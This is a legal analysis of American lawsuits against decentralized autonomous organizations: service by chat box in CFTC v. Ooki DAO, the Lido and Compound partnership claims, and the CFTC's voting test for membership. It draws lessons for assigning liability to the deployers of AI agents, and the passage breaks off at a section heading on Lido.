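# What lawsuits against decentralized autonomous organizations teach about liability for AI agents

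## DAOs, AI agents and the kinds of ruling the cases contain

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that acts through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Its members usually steer it by voting with tokens that people can buy and sell. Most DAOs have never registered as companies. Since 2017, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported on an early DAO, regulators and judges have been working out case by case who is responsible when a DAO breaks a law or loses people's money.

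People who must assign responsibility for AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools or accounts, with little step-by-step direction. Like a DAO's software, it can move money without anyone approving that particular payment, and an injured person then has to find somebody behind the program who can pay. The plainest difference is that a DAO has voters, sometimes thousands of them, who come and go as they trade tokens, while an AI agent usually has one deployer, the person or firm that put it to work and set its task and permissions.

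### One proposal, from vote to payment

Suppose a DAO runs a lending service, and a member wants it to pay an outside firm $50,000 to check its code for flaws. The founders have already written the DAO's smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain that run when their conditions are met. Despite the name, these aren't necessarily legal contracts. One holds the treasury, the DAO's common funds, and another counts votes. The member posts the proposal, and holders of tradable governance tokens have a few days to vote on it, typically with one vote per token. If the proposal passes, the treasury contract sends the $50,000 without an officer signing a check.

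Voting by token favors large holders. *Suing a DAO* (Christopher, 2025), a study of American litigation, cites a vote at the lending DAO Compound that passed by 1,119,629 to 195,969. According to the complaint in a later suit, three firms cast nearly 800,000 of the yes votes, or about 60 percent of all votes cast. Without them the proposal would still have led by roughly 320,000 to 196,000, though it might have fallen short of a minimum turnout, if there was one. The complaint also alleges that nine people controlled at least 51.56 percent of Compound's tokens in December 2022, and that most holders predictably do not vote.

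The code also does not always carry out the vote by itself. Founders often keep administrator keys, credentials that let the holder change or pause a smart contract or move its funds. According to Christopher's account of a suit over Olympus DAO, the plaintiff alleged that developers altered smart contracts and added new ones during the dispute. A developer had earlier described what the team retained as "a few non-critical powers." In other cases, a vote is more like an instruction that somebody must carry out. An investment fund alleges that Hector DAO's token holders voted for the DAO to buy back their tokens, and that the people in charge never did so. The operator of a running system is whoever actually controls it, by holding its keys, running its website or being able to stop it. A DAO can therefore have an operator, whatever its founders call it.

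### AI agents that keep running

A chatbot responds to a person's message and then stops. An AI agent works in a loop. It takes an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, reads the result, and chooses the next action, until it finishes the task or reaches the limit of its permissions. A persistent agent keeps acting between human instructions.

Suppose a wholesaler connects a persistent agent to its email, stock records and payment account and tells it to keep the warehouse supplied. Late on a Sunday, the stock of printer paper falls below a threshold, and the agent compares two suppliers, places an order and pays. Nobody at the firm chose the supplier or knows of the purchase until Monday. The wholesaler is the deployer and probably the operator, although a hosting company that could switch the agent off might also qualify as an operator. The company that trained the underlying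 model and whoever wrote the software around it are both developers, a term that covers anyone who writes software or creates a model, whether or not they run it.

Christopher makes the connection herself at the end of her study, writing that AI sharpens the question of whether something is a technology or an actor.

### The legal categories

Under American law, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, whether or not they meant to. This is the legal form that most worries DAO members, and Christopher reports that most commentators would treat an unregistered DAO as a general partnership by default.

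Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a creditor can make any one of them pay the whole debt. If a court awards $900,000 against three equal partners and two of them are bankrupt or out of reach, the plaintiff can collect all of it from the third, who must then try to recover $300,000 from each of the others. This is alarming for someone who holds a few dollars' worth of governance tokens. Christopher also thinks it is unfair, because small holders cannot direct what the DAO does.

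An unincorporated association is a looser kind of group, joined by consent for a common purpose but not registered as a company. It need not seek a profit. People can create one inadvertently, and its members need not all be identifiable, according to *Sue Or Be Sued* (2025), a Bloomberg Government article by lawyers, two of whom had defended MakerDAO, another lending DAO, in court. The label can decide whether a plaintiff may sue the group under its own name. Whether the members are also personally liable for its debts is a separate question.

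Both of these forms lack limited liability. Shareholders of a corporation and owners of a limited liability company can ordinarily lose only what they invested. In a limited partnership, at least one general partner manages the business and bears full liability, while passive partners risk only their stake. Christopher argues that a large DAO most closely resembles a limited partnership, with a few big holders managing it and the rest passive. But all of these protections require registration with a state, and most DAOs have not registered. A DAO can fix this with a legal wrapper, a registered entity around it that can hold property, be sued and limit its members' liability. Wyoming, Tennessee, Vermont and Utah are among the states that let DAOs register.

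When one or two people run the whole DAO, plaintiffs tend to argue an alter ego theory instead. They ask the court to treat the entity and its owner as the same person, often because the owner mixed the entity's money with his own.

Finally, agency is a relation in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal is legally responsible for much of what the agent does in that role. The agent in this sense is a human being or a company, so a plaintiff can sue the agent too. So far, AI agents do not have this legal status, despite their name.

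### How much each ruling proves

A civil suit begins with a complaint, the plaintiff's account of what the defendant did and why the law forbids it. Much of what American judges have written about DAOs came soon after the complaint, before anyone had tested the plaintiff's account.

Defendants usually begin by filing a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would give the plaintiff a legal claim. A judge who denies the motion has found the claim legally possible and plausible on the alleged facts, but has not decided whether those facts are true. In November 2024 a federal judge in California largely refused to dismiss a suit over Lido DAO, whose service lets people earn returns on cryptocurrency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025), a law firm's note on the ruling, accurately reports that the judge found plausible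 allegations that three investment firms took part in governing the DAO, but not that a fourth did. The headline of Qureshi's press article, *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions*, wrongly reports a finding of liability.

If a motion to dismiss fails, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The judge can then grant summary judgment if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Otherwise, the case goes to trial.

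None of this happens if the defendant never appears. The court clerk can then enter a default, which records that a defendant who received the papers did not respond in time. A judge who later issues a default judgment takes the factual allegations as admitted, checks that they amount to a violation, and orders a remedy. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, won a default judgment against Ooki DAO, which ran a trading platform. The CFTC sued in September 2022, the clerk entered default in January 2023, and that June the judge ordered the DAO to pay money, stay out of commodities trading and take down its website. The judgment binds the DAO like any other, but it deserves less weight as a statement of law because no defendant argued the other side. Outside groups that the judge allowed to file briefs made this point and urged the court not to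 make extensive findings "on the one-sided record before it." Bloomberg Government reported in September 2025 that no court had yet decided on the merits whether a DAO can be sued at all.

A settlement proves even less, because the parties agree on terms and the plaintiff drops the case without a judge finding that anyone did anything wrong. A plaintiff can also voluntarily dismiss a case without settling, perhaps because the money has run out or another court looks more promising.

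A trial verdict is the strongest finding of fact, since a jury reaches it after hearing evidence from both sides, and in a criminal case the jury must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt. The nearest example is the prosecution of Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. In August 2025, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate a money transmitting business (IRS, *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted*, 2025). The jury could not agree on two more serious charges, of laundering money and evading sanctions, which left those charges undecided and open to retrial.

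Even the conviction is provisional, because Storm has asked for an acquittal under a rule that lets the judge throw out charges when the prosecution's evidence is legally insufficient (yyctrader, *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*). The judge had not decided by late August 2026, when she set the retrial for April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

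Appeal rulings carry more authority, but only on the question the court decided. In *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC* (2025), an appeal from the suit over Compound, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to move the dispute to arbitration. The Ninth Circuit held that the firm had given up any right to arbitrate by litigating for twenty months. The judges did not consider whether Compound is a partnership, and they marked the decision as not precedent.

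### The cases

Christopher read the complaints, motions and docket entries in eleven suits in American courts that named a DAO as a defendant, to see how the plaintiffs described the DAO and how they served it with the papers. Five of the suits concern what she calls closely held DAOs, which a handful of people own or run. In these, the plaintiffs mostly treated the DAO and its owners as one. Four concern large DAOs with many token holders. In these, the plaintiffs usually alleged a general partnership and pursued its wealthiest participants, while the DAO itself mostly did not respond. In the last two suits, the DAO was the sole defendant.

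Classifying a DAO as closely held or large takes judgment. Christopher counts Olympus DAO as closely held, even though it sold tokens to the public, because the complaint describes an inner circle in control. She counts Compound as large, although the complaint against it also describes a few people in control.

The sample is also effectively smaller than eleven because some of the suits overlap. They involve only nine DAOs, since one plaintiff sued Olympus twice and bZx DAO later changed its name to Ooki DAO. The same lawyers brought the suits over Compound and Lido, against some of the same investors. A search for defendants called DAOs can also miss relevant suits. Christopher mentions but does not count a patent suit against "Compound Protocol" that is nearly identical to one in her sample.

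In her case histories, she identifies a settlement in only two of the eleven cases, although she writes that most of the early cases have settled. Plaintiffs dropped three others and refiled one of those in state court within days. One case ended in a default judgment, one failed because the court lacked jurisdiction over the defendants who appeared, one lapsed when the plaintiffs stopped pursuing it, and one stalled in bankruptcy. Two were still going when she wrote. Some of the dropped cases may well have ended in private settlements, as she presumes, but a dismissal alone doesn't show that.

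Information about the later stages of the Compound and Lido suits comes partly from *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025), which also covers *Risley*, an appeal about a decentralized exchange, where smart contracts handle the trades without a company acting as intermediary. The table adds *Risley* and the Storm prosecution to Christopher's eleven suits. It gives the year each case was filed, except in the last two rows, which give the year of the ruling or verdict.

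| Case | Year | Alleged harm | Who was pursued | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thayer v. Furie* | 2022 | Sale of a "unique" digital collectible for over $500,000, then free release of 46 identical ones | PegzDAO, its owner and his company | Settled |
| *Liang v. Bara* (two suits) | 2022 | Broken contracts over Olympus tokens | Olympus DAO, a related foundation and developers | Plaintiff dropped both |
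| *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* | 2022 | Theft of $55 million after a phishing attack | The DAO under both names, two founders, four companies | Motion to dismiss denied in part; settled 2023 |
| *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* | 2022 | Unregistered trading platform without customer checks | The DAO alone | Default judgment, 2023 |
| *True Return Systems v. MakerDAO* | 2022 | Patent infringement | The DAO alone | Plaintiff dropped it, 2024 |
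| *Houghton v. Leshner* | 2022 | Sale of unregistered securities | Compound DAO, two developers, five firms | Motion to dismiss denied; arbitration refused on appeal, 2025 |
| *Basic v. BProtocol Foundation* | 2023 | Sale of a loss-protection scheme that became insolvent | Bancor DAO, two companies, four individuals | Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction, 2024 |
| *Beck v. Palmer* | 2023 | Unpaid wages | PatronsDAO, its alleged owner and his company | Lapsed after bankruptcies, 2024 |
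| *Samuels v. Lido DAO* | 2023 | Sale of unregistered securities | Lido DAO and four investment firms | Motions to dismiss largely denied, 2024; arbitration refused, 2025 |
| *Newton AC/DC Fund v. Hector DAO* | 2024 | Ignored vote to buy back tokens; squandered treasury | Hector DAO, one of its principals and an unknown account holder | Stalled in bankruptcy as of 2025 |
| *Risley v. Universal Navigation* | 2025 | Sale of unregistered securities | The company behind a decentralized exchange | Appeal court found no plausible claim that it was the legal seller |
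| *United States v. Storm* | 2025 | Moving and laundering criminal proceeds; evading sanctions | A co-founder of Tornado Cash | Convicted on one count; no verdict on two; retrial set for April 2027 |

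## Finding a defendant that can be sued and delivering the papers

Before a court considers who was at fault, the plaintiff needs a defendant with capacity, meaning one that the law allows people to sue. The plaintiff must also deliver the complaint and a summons in a way the court accepts, which lawyers call service of process. Both requirements are easy to meet when the defendant is a company with a registered address. A DAO may have no address or officers, and defenders of DAOs have argued that there is nobody to sue because the defendant is only software. A federal judge had to address that argument in detail in the CFTC's case against Ooki DAO.

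### How a company became Ooki DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a trading service through their company, bZeroX LLC. Customers put up collateral and made leveraged bets on the relative prices of two digital currencies. The company ran the website, charged fees and held the administrator keys to the code and the customers' funds. In August 2021 the company transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, and the founders handed over the keys. Token holders then voted on how to use them.

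According to the CFTC, the service then ran as before, except that the fees went into the DAO's treasury. The agency alleged that the founders expected the transfer to put the business beyond regulators' reach. It settled with the founders on September 22, 2022, and sued the DAO the same day.

The agency said it could find no office and no one with authority to accept the papers. It therefore submitted them through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted notice in the DAO's online forum. The DeFi Education Fund described the chat box in a court filing as a pop-up messenger that visitors opened by clicking an icon in the corner of the page. On October 3, 2022, Judge William Orrick approved this method of service and treated the DAO as served on the day the agency had sued.

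Four outsiders objected, and the judge let them file briefs as amici curiae, or friends of the court. They were the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, the DeFi Education Fund, which advocates for finance run by smart contracts, and LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers. He treated their briefs as requests to reconsider and answered them in the *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022).

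### Why Judge Orrick let the suit proceed

The amici compared suing a DAO to suing the internet, but Orrick looked at who had held the keys. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used them to run the service. Token holders had since taken over the keys and were making the same kinds of decisions, so the agency could sue them as a group. Orrick limited this to "this specific case." The reasoning depends on the facts of that case and would not obviously cover a program that nobody could change and nobody voted on.

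He then had to decide what kind of group it was. Federal procedure leaves this question to state law, and California lets people sue an unincorporated association under the name it uses. To qualify, a group must consist of two or more persons who have joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, and fairness must require a court to recognize it.

No one disputed that token holders were persons, but the amici argued that they hadn't consented to anything together, since different people cast different votes at different times. Orrick replied that the test is whether they consented to join the group, and that a holder who didn't want a say in running the DAO could have sold the tokens or given them away. He found that their common purpose was to govern the DAO, and particularly to spend its treasury.

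To dispute that this purpose was lawful, Andreessen Horowitz relied on California decisions that street gangs are not unincorporated associations because their purpose is criminal. Orrick thought the comparison was poor because running a commodity exchange is legal for anyone who follows the rules, even if Ooki DAO had allegedly broken them. On fairness, he reasoned that the platform was allegedly violating federal law and "someone must be responsible."

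He added that the DAO would also qualify under the federal definition, which does not require a lawful purpose. A plaintiff in a state with less accommodating law could use the federal definition instead, but only for a claim under federal law. According to lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government, the federal route is also open only to associations that the common law recognizes.

All of this concerned only the DAO's capacity to be sued. Orrick declined to decide at that stage whether the commodities statute applied to the DAO. He counted all token holders as part of the association, whether or not they voted, but only for the purpose of serving it with the lawsuit.

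### Why a chat box was good enough

Service rules give plaintiffs a series of fallbacks. A plaintiff ordinarily delivers the papers to an association's officer or authorized agent, but Ooki DAO had neither. California also permits delivery to a member if a copy is also mailed to the association's last known address, but the DAO had no address. The remaining option was a provision that lets a judge approve any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice" when no other rule covers the case.

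Orrick relied on a 2002 Ninth Circuit decision allowing service by email on a foreign business that had arranged to be reachable only that way. Ooki DAO had likewise chosen its chat box and forum as its points of contact. Forum discussions usually led to a straw poll before any binding vote, so at least some voters evidently read the forum. After the CFTC posted there, users discussed the lawsuit, the DAO's Twitter account mentioned it, and there was a straw poll on how to respond.

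Critics doubted that this was enough. The CFTC pointed out that its forum post had received more than 100 views, but some of the legal experts in Bloomberg Law's *Where's Ooki?* said it was unclear whether any of those readers could act for the DAO. The DeFi Education Fund argued that the agency had to show that its method of service would reach the token holders who voted. Orrick answered that a plaintiff suing an organization does not have to notify every member.

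The ruling is weaker support for service by chat box than it first appears. At a hearing on December 7, 2022, the CFTC said it knew of token holders living in the United States, including Bean and Kistner. Judge Orrick had not known this, and he noted that the agency had never explained why it had not served the two men, according to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on DAO* (2022). He ordered it to do so. Their lawyer accepted the papers for them as individuals only, and said that neither could vote his tokens any longer. Orrick still wrote that the chat box and forum met the legal requirements, and called personal service on the founders a "belt-and-suspenders" measure. But he dated service from December 20, after the founders had received the papers, rather than from September, as he had first ordered.

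### How silence turned into a judgment

The amici had warned that the CFTC had designed the suit to end in default, leaving nobody to argue the important questions. Orrick was not persuaded. He wrote that the DAO knew about the suit, so not appearing would be a "strategic decision." The DAO did not appear, and the default described earlier followed.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Orrick decided the question he had postponed, whether the DAO was a "person" under the commodities statute. The statute's definition of a person includes associations. Taking the CFTC's facts as true, he relied on his earlier finding that the complaint described an association. He had made that finding to resolve the dispute over service, and it now became part of the basis for liability. The amici filed a brief and argued at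 the hearing, but they could not put on a defense for the DAO.

Orrick also had to confirm that his court had personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over this particular defendant. Because the statute allows papers to be served nationwide, contacts with the United States as a whole were enough. The CFTC submitted declarations that, while in the country, Kistner had acted for the DAO and Bean had advertised the service on Twitter. Jurisdiction would have been harder to establish over an anonymous group with no known member in the United States, even if the group could be served through a chat box.

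### Dolphin CL and the Lido case

In the suit over Lido DAO, a new company, Dolphin CL, LLC, also argued that a DAO is only software. Lido's founders lived abroad or could not be found, and the DAO did not respond to the complaint. In June 2024 the court allowed alternative service. Dolphin appeared only after that, "with respect to" Lido DAO, to prevent a default judgment.

Dolphin described Lido as a set of programs that anyone could copy and run. It said the DAO could not have launched them because the DAO was "another smart contract system, not a legal entity or natural persons." In his November 2024 order, Judge Vince Chhabria answered that the complaint described the actions of "an entity run by people." The complaint alleged that token holders voted on decisions, and that the DAO kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. Dolphin had argued that the votes were merely polls.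 It also argued that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity, which the judge called circular.

Chhabria also distinguished the code from the people running it. Even if anybody could deploy Lido's code, the plaintiff was suing the entity that operated one particular deployment. The investment firms also being sued did not rely on Dolphin's argument, and Chhabria wrote that they "do not have the audacity to argue that Lido is just software."

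Chhabria found it unclear whether Dolphin could speak for the DAO, because the company seemed to disclaim any connection to Lido, suggesting that unaffiliated token holders had created it. In an earlier case, the individuals who moved to dismiss claims against internet domain names had some connection to those names. The plaintiff had answered Dolphin's arguments anyway, so the judge left open whether Dolphin's appearance was enough to prevent a default.

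Unlike Orrick, Chhabria treated the DAO as a general partnership, which mattered because the plaintiff wanted to make the investment firms pay as partners. Both judges relied on allegations not yet proven. They agreed that a DAO's use of software does not by itself defeat a lawsuit, but neither held that software can be a defendant.

### Twitter messages, anonymous letters and an uncertain default

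Other judges have approved similar methods of service with much less explanation. In the patent suit against MakerDAO, the judge required a direct message on Twitter, a forum post, an email to the support address and a paper copy to an address in Santa Cruz, California, according to the case docket on Justia, *True Return Systems, LLC v. MakerDAO*. He refused the plaintiff's request to backdate service to October 12, 2022.

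The same plaintiff sued Compound Protocol, the lending service that Compound DAO governs. The judge in that case first asked whether the defendant was an unincorporated association or a partnership, because under New York law the answer affects how to serve it and whom to name. The plaintiff called the defendant a partnership but said the proposed method of service would work either way. The judge then allowed service by Twitter, forum and email without deciding which it was. Kramer Levin's *Do DAOs Need to Worry About Infringing Patents* concludes that courts are increasingly unlikely to let a DAO escape a suit only because nobody can identify a person to receive the papers.

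After the plaintiff served MakerDAO, someone using the name @makerDAOdai wrote to the judge that the organization's activities were beyond the reach of regulators. The letters continued for months, and nobody established who was writing them. The clerk entered a default, and the plaintiff asked for about $17.8 million. MakerDAO hired lawyers in the summer of 2023, and the judge set aside the default that October, according to the case history *True Return Systems v. MakerDAO*. MakerDAO moved to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that it could not be sued because it was neither a person nor a corporate entity.

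No judge ruled on that argument. In August 2024 the DeFi Education Fund bought the patent and dedicated it to the public, and in return the plaintiff dropped both suits, according to Law360's *True Return Systems, LLC v. MakerDAO*.

Accounts of the Bancor case conflict. A&O Shearman's *Western District Of Texas Dismisses Putative* reports that a federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit in September 2024, after adopting a recommendation that found the court lacked jurisdiction over the defendants. *Texas Court Rules Against Unresponsive Crypto DAO* (Corso, 2025) reports that a judge entered a default judgment on March 13, 2025, against an exchange that had ignored an online summons. Law360's *Basic et al v. BProtocol Foundation et al* lists the dismissal and the default under the same case number.

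The 2024 dismissal therefore did not end the matter for the DAO itself. But Corso also wrote of penalties that "may be handed down," which suggests the judge had not fixed a sum. That would fit an entry of default, or a judgment on liability alone, better than a final award. The case is safe evidence of little more than Bancor DAO's failure to answer.

### Who will speak for a DAO

An organization with a treasury and a plausible defense may still let a plaintiff win, partly because of cost and partly because people fear personal liability. Kramer Levin (2023) describes a collective action problem, in which everyone with a stake would benefit from a defense but no one volunteers to run it and pay for it. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* observed that whoever appeared in court for Ooki DAO would have singled themselves out. If the DAO turned out to be a general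 partnership, that appearance might have been the first evidence that the person was a partner.

Even an outside group can run into this problem. When the Crypto Council for Innovation, a trade association, asked to file an amicus brief in the MakerDAO case, the judge ordered it to disclose whether its members held MakerDAO tokens, because a group's partiality is relevant to whether a court should hear it. The anonymous letter-writer objected that such disclosures "could be used to attribute liability." The fear was reasonable because, as Kramer Levin pointed out, the information would give the plaintiff names of token holders to pursue for damages. The council said it knew nothing about its members' holdings beyond what was public, and the judge eventually refused to let it take part.

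A DAO that doesn't answer a lawsuit can end up in default. This happened to the DAO in the Bancor case, while the defendants who contested jurisdiction won a dismissal. MakerDAO got its default set aside by appearing with lawyers. A legal wrapper avoids much of the problem because it can hire lawyers and answer in its own name.

### Tracing an AI agent to a person

The claim that "it is only software" is true of an AI agent. The agent is not a legal person, and acting on its own does not make it an unincorporated association, because an association needs at least two persons who have joined together. But the deployer cannot use this as a defense. Chhabria's distinction between Lido's code and one running deployment of it applies directly. Thousands of people may run copies of the same model, and the plaintiff is looking for whoever ran the copy that caused the harm.

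Finding and serving a defendant is often easy. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent from the earlier example orders paper and the payment fails, the supplier has an invoice naming the wholesaler and can serve it at its registered address. The collective action problem also mostly disappears because the agent has only one deployer.

A defendant is hard to find when an agent deals with strangers under a name that doesn't identify a person or company. Suppose a persistent agent runs an online shop, takes a $12,000 deposit from a café owner for two coffee machines, and never ships them. The owner has an email address, a website and a receipt. Several businesses may hold records that connect these to the agent's deployer.

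| Record | Who holds it | What it may show | Where the trail may end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Bank or card processor | The account holder's name and identity documents | A shell company, or someone who lent out the account |
| Hosting | Company that runs the server | Billing details, logins and who can switch the agent off | False details, or a computer in the deployer's home |
| Model account | Company that provides the model | The paying customer and perhaps the instructions given to the agent | An open-weight model, which the deployer can run without an account |
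| Wallet | The public blockchain, and any exchange that handled the money | Each transfer, and the customer who cashed out | Funds that never reach an exchange that checks identities |

The payment record is usually the best place to start, because the café owner already has the receipt and banks have to check who their customers are. The model account could reveal more about fault, since its logs may show what the deployer told the agent to do, but the owner probably can't tell which company supplied the model. Companies also routinely delete logs, so asking quickly for them to be preserved can matter more than drafting the complaint well.

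These businesses are unlikely to give a customer's name to a stranger who asks. In the United States, the owner can sue an unnamed "Doe" defendant and ask the judge for early discovery, which would allow subpoenas to the bank or host before the case properly begins. The amici in Ooki wanted the CFTC to do this, but Orrick rejected the idea as unnecessary because the agency was suing an organization and not its individual members. With an AI agent, there is no organization to sue in place of individuals, so suing a Doe defendant and seeking early discovery becomes the normal route.

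If the records don't identify anyone to serve, a judge might allow service through the agent's email address or shop chat, on the same reasoning as in Ooki. Kramer Levin notes that courts have considered new methods of service for defendants known by little more than a blockchain address. But an agent's inbox is a worse place to leave a summons than a DAO's forum. In Ooki, people discussed the lawsuit and held a straw poll on it. A persistent agent might treat the summons as a customer complaint and reply to it without any person learning of the lawsuit. A judge who wants evidence of actual notice should ask for some sign that a person has seen the papers.

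The café owner may then have to consider suing someone other than the deployer, such as the developer or the host. But a company isn't liable just because it is easy to find.

### What identifiers would add

Several proposals would attach an identity to an agent before anything goes wrong. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, even a single chat session, linked to information that people dealing with it can look up. After an incident, officials would know whom to investigate, and anyone affected would know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Chan and colleagues think the case for identifiers is strongest where agents handle money or contact real people.

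In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose extending the standards behind website logins so that an agent carries credentials showing which user it acts for and what that user has allowed it to do. In the coffee machine case, the owner's bank or a marketplace could have refused to deal with a shop whose agent had no such credentials. If the agent had carried credentials and the sale had gone ahead, they would have been useful evidence of who had deployed it.

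How much this helps depends on who checks the name behind the identifier. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, would give each agent a token that points to a registration file. The token belongs to a wallet, which a person can hold without giving a name. Other people could reliably recognize the agent from one deal to the next and still not know whom to sue. An identifier tied to a bank's identity check would be much stronger, although a fraudster could still borrow or steal someone else's account.

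Identifiers are also least effective against the people who cause the most trouble. A deployer who expects lawsuits will not register voluntarily, and open-weight models can run without registration. Enforcement is therefore left to platforms, banks and other counterparties, which can refuse agents that lack identification. Refusing them would burden people with honest reasons for anonymity, including some of the token holders who worried about theft and personal safety in the MakerDAO letters. A registry could partly address that concern by sealing names until a court orders their release.

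Even a verified name may belong to an employee who opened the account, while someone else controls the agent. California already lets unincorporated associations register a person to accept court papers for them. Including such a person's name and address in an agent's identifier would be simpler and might help more with service, since a plaintiff would not have to start by serving papers through a chat box.

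## Deciding who counts as a member

Serving a DAO with court papers leaves open who has to pay. If the treasury is empty, or nobody will open it, the plaintiff turns to the members. A corporation can look up its shareholders, but a DAO has only a shifting set of blockchain addresses, and people join without signing anything. A court therefore has to work out afterward who the members were.

Regulators, plaintiffs and judges have used or considered four tests for who counts as a member of a DAO. The broadest includes anyone who holds a governance token. A narrower test requires the holder to have voted, and a still narrower one includes only people who can play a meaningful part in management, usually because they hold a lot of tokens. The narrowest includes only the founders. Lido DAO's members would be everyone who has bought its token on an exchange under the broadest test, but only its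 three founders under the narrowest.

### The CFTC's voting test

The voting test comes from the CFTC's *In the Matter of bZeroX, LLC*, the September 2022 order that settled the agency's case against Ooki DAO's founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, and their company. For the period when the founders ran the trading service through the company, the agency could use the ordinary rule in the commodities statute that people who control a company are liable for its violations if they knowingly bring them about or don't act in good faith. The agency relied on the founders' votes to hold them liable for what happened after they handed the service to the DAO.

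The agency first classified Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association under federal law. It reasoned that token holders shared the objective of governing the trading service and that voting was "an unambiguous way" to join in, so anyone who voted tokens to affect a result had become a member. The agency then cited state-law decisions that hold members of a for-profit association personally liable for its debts, as partners are. It found that Ooki DAO was for profit because, among other things, it charged fees, had distributed revenue to its members and had never presented itself as a nonprofit. In a nonprofit association, a member's liability depends on the law of principal and agent, and membership alone is not enough.

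Bean and Kistner had done much more than vote. The day after the handover, they proposed a budget for marketing, development and legal costs, which token holders approved, and they kept promoting the service. Kistner had also told users on a public call that when regulators asked the service to comply, nothing could be done "because we've given it all to the community." But the agency treated them as members only because they had voted, and by that reasoning a stranger who had voted once would also be a member.

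The founders and the company agreed to pay $250,000, with each liable for the full amount, but neither admitted nor denied the findings. The commissioners issued the order themselves, so no judge reviewed the theory. The founders also did not consent to private plaintiffs using the findings against them. The order is mainly good evidence of what one agency was prepared to argue about membership.

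### Mersinger's objections

One commissioner voted against it. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Enforcement Actions*, accepted that the founders were liable for what their company had done and that a DAO must obey the commodities laws like anyone else. She objected to making individuals pay for the DAO's violations because they had voted.

Mersinger began with the statute, in which Congress had provided three ways to hold one person responsible for another's violation: the violator was acting as that person's agent, that person controlled the violator, or that person willfully helped. Membership in the same association is not one of them. To support personal liability, the agency had cited three private suits under state law: two contract disputes and a slip-and-fall case in which the plaintiff won $7,500 for a broken leg. Mersinger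 thought these cases were a poor basis for penalties that only a government can impose.

Mersinger also argued that the test would discourage token holders from voting, even for a proposal to start complying with the law. If two people own tokens while the DAO holds a single vote, on a subject unrelated to commodities law, and only one of them votes, only the voter would become liable for the DAO's violations.

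The agency had also announced the test for the first time in an enforcement action, without seeking public comment. She would have preferred a formal rule, or at least a public roundtable or published guidance. The following month, the venture capital firm Haun Ventures petitioned the agency for a rule, according to the law firm Proskauer.

Mersinger thought the agency could have held the same two founders liable for aiding and abetting, which requires a violation, knowledge of the wrongdoing and intentional help. They had set up the DAO to run the same unlawful service, said publicly that they expected the new structure to protect it from regulators, and kept advertising it. Someone who had cast one vote on an unrelated matter would not have met this standard.

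### How well the voting test holds up

JD Supra's *A DAO Is No Defense, CFTC Says* points out that the CFTC's theory was not unique. In its 2017 report on an early DAO, the Securities and Exchange Commission had noted that securities law defines an exchange to include unincorporated groups. This supports the view that a regulator can pursue the group, which Mersinger had accepted, but it does not show that every voter owes the group's penalties.

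A more practical defense is that membership is easier to prove than fault. A blockchain records which addresses voted, while proving aiding and abetting means finding out what each person knew. Mersinger anticipated this argument and thought that bypassing the statute's requirements would be even worse if the reason was that they might be hard to meet. Her objection seems right for a government penalty. A private creditor with an unpaid bill is in a different position, because partnership law has always let creditors collect from partners who did nothing wrong. The usual justification is that partners share the gains and have a say in the business, but a person with a few tokens has very little of either.

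The voting test is also hard to apply at Compound, the lending DAO, where token holders can assign their voting rights to someone else, according to Blockworks' *Securities lawsuit against Compound founders, investors to proceed*. The delegate then votes with tokens that belong to other people, and the owners never vote. It is unclear whether the CFTC's reasoning would make the owner or the delegate a member. If ownership matters most, it should be the owner, but the delegate is the one who helps govern.

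In the lawsuit against Ooki DAO, Judge Orrick counted token holders who hadn't voted as members too, but only for the purpose of serving the lawsuit. The DAO then defaulted, so he never had to decide which token holders would owe the penalty.

### What Orrick decided about Compound

*Houghton v. Leshner*, the securities suit over Compound, also came before Orrick. The plaintiffs had invested very little. According to The Block's *Compound DAO sued by plaintiffs who held only $100 in COMP tokens*, one bought $75 worth of COMP when a token cost $130, and the other two bought $2 and $3 worth.

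The plaintiffs sued the DAO, its founders Robert Leshner and Geoffrey Hayes, and five firms that had allegedly helped to run the business, including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. They alleged that these firms had made, discussed and voted on proposals. They did not claim that everyone like themselves belonged to a partnership.

In September 2023 Orrick refused to dismiss the suit. He found it plausible that each defendant had solicited the public to buy tokens, Blockworks reported. That finding concerns each defendant's own alleged conduct. Under federal securities law, someone who successfully urges others to buy an unregistered security, partly for personal gain or to benefit the security's owner, can be liable as a seller without being anyone's partner. Orrick left the "exact contours of liability" for summary judgment or trial. *Houghton* therefore supports suing active investors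 in a DAO, but it helps only a little in deciding who the DAO's members are.

### Why Lido could be a partnership

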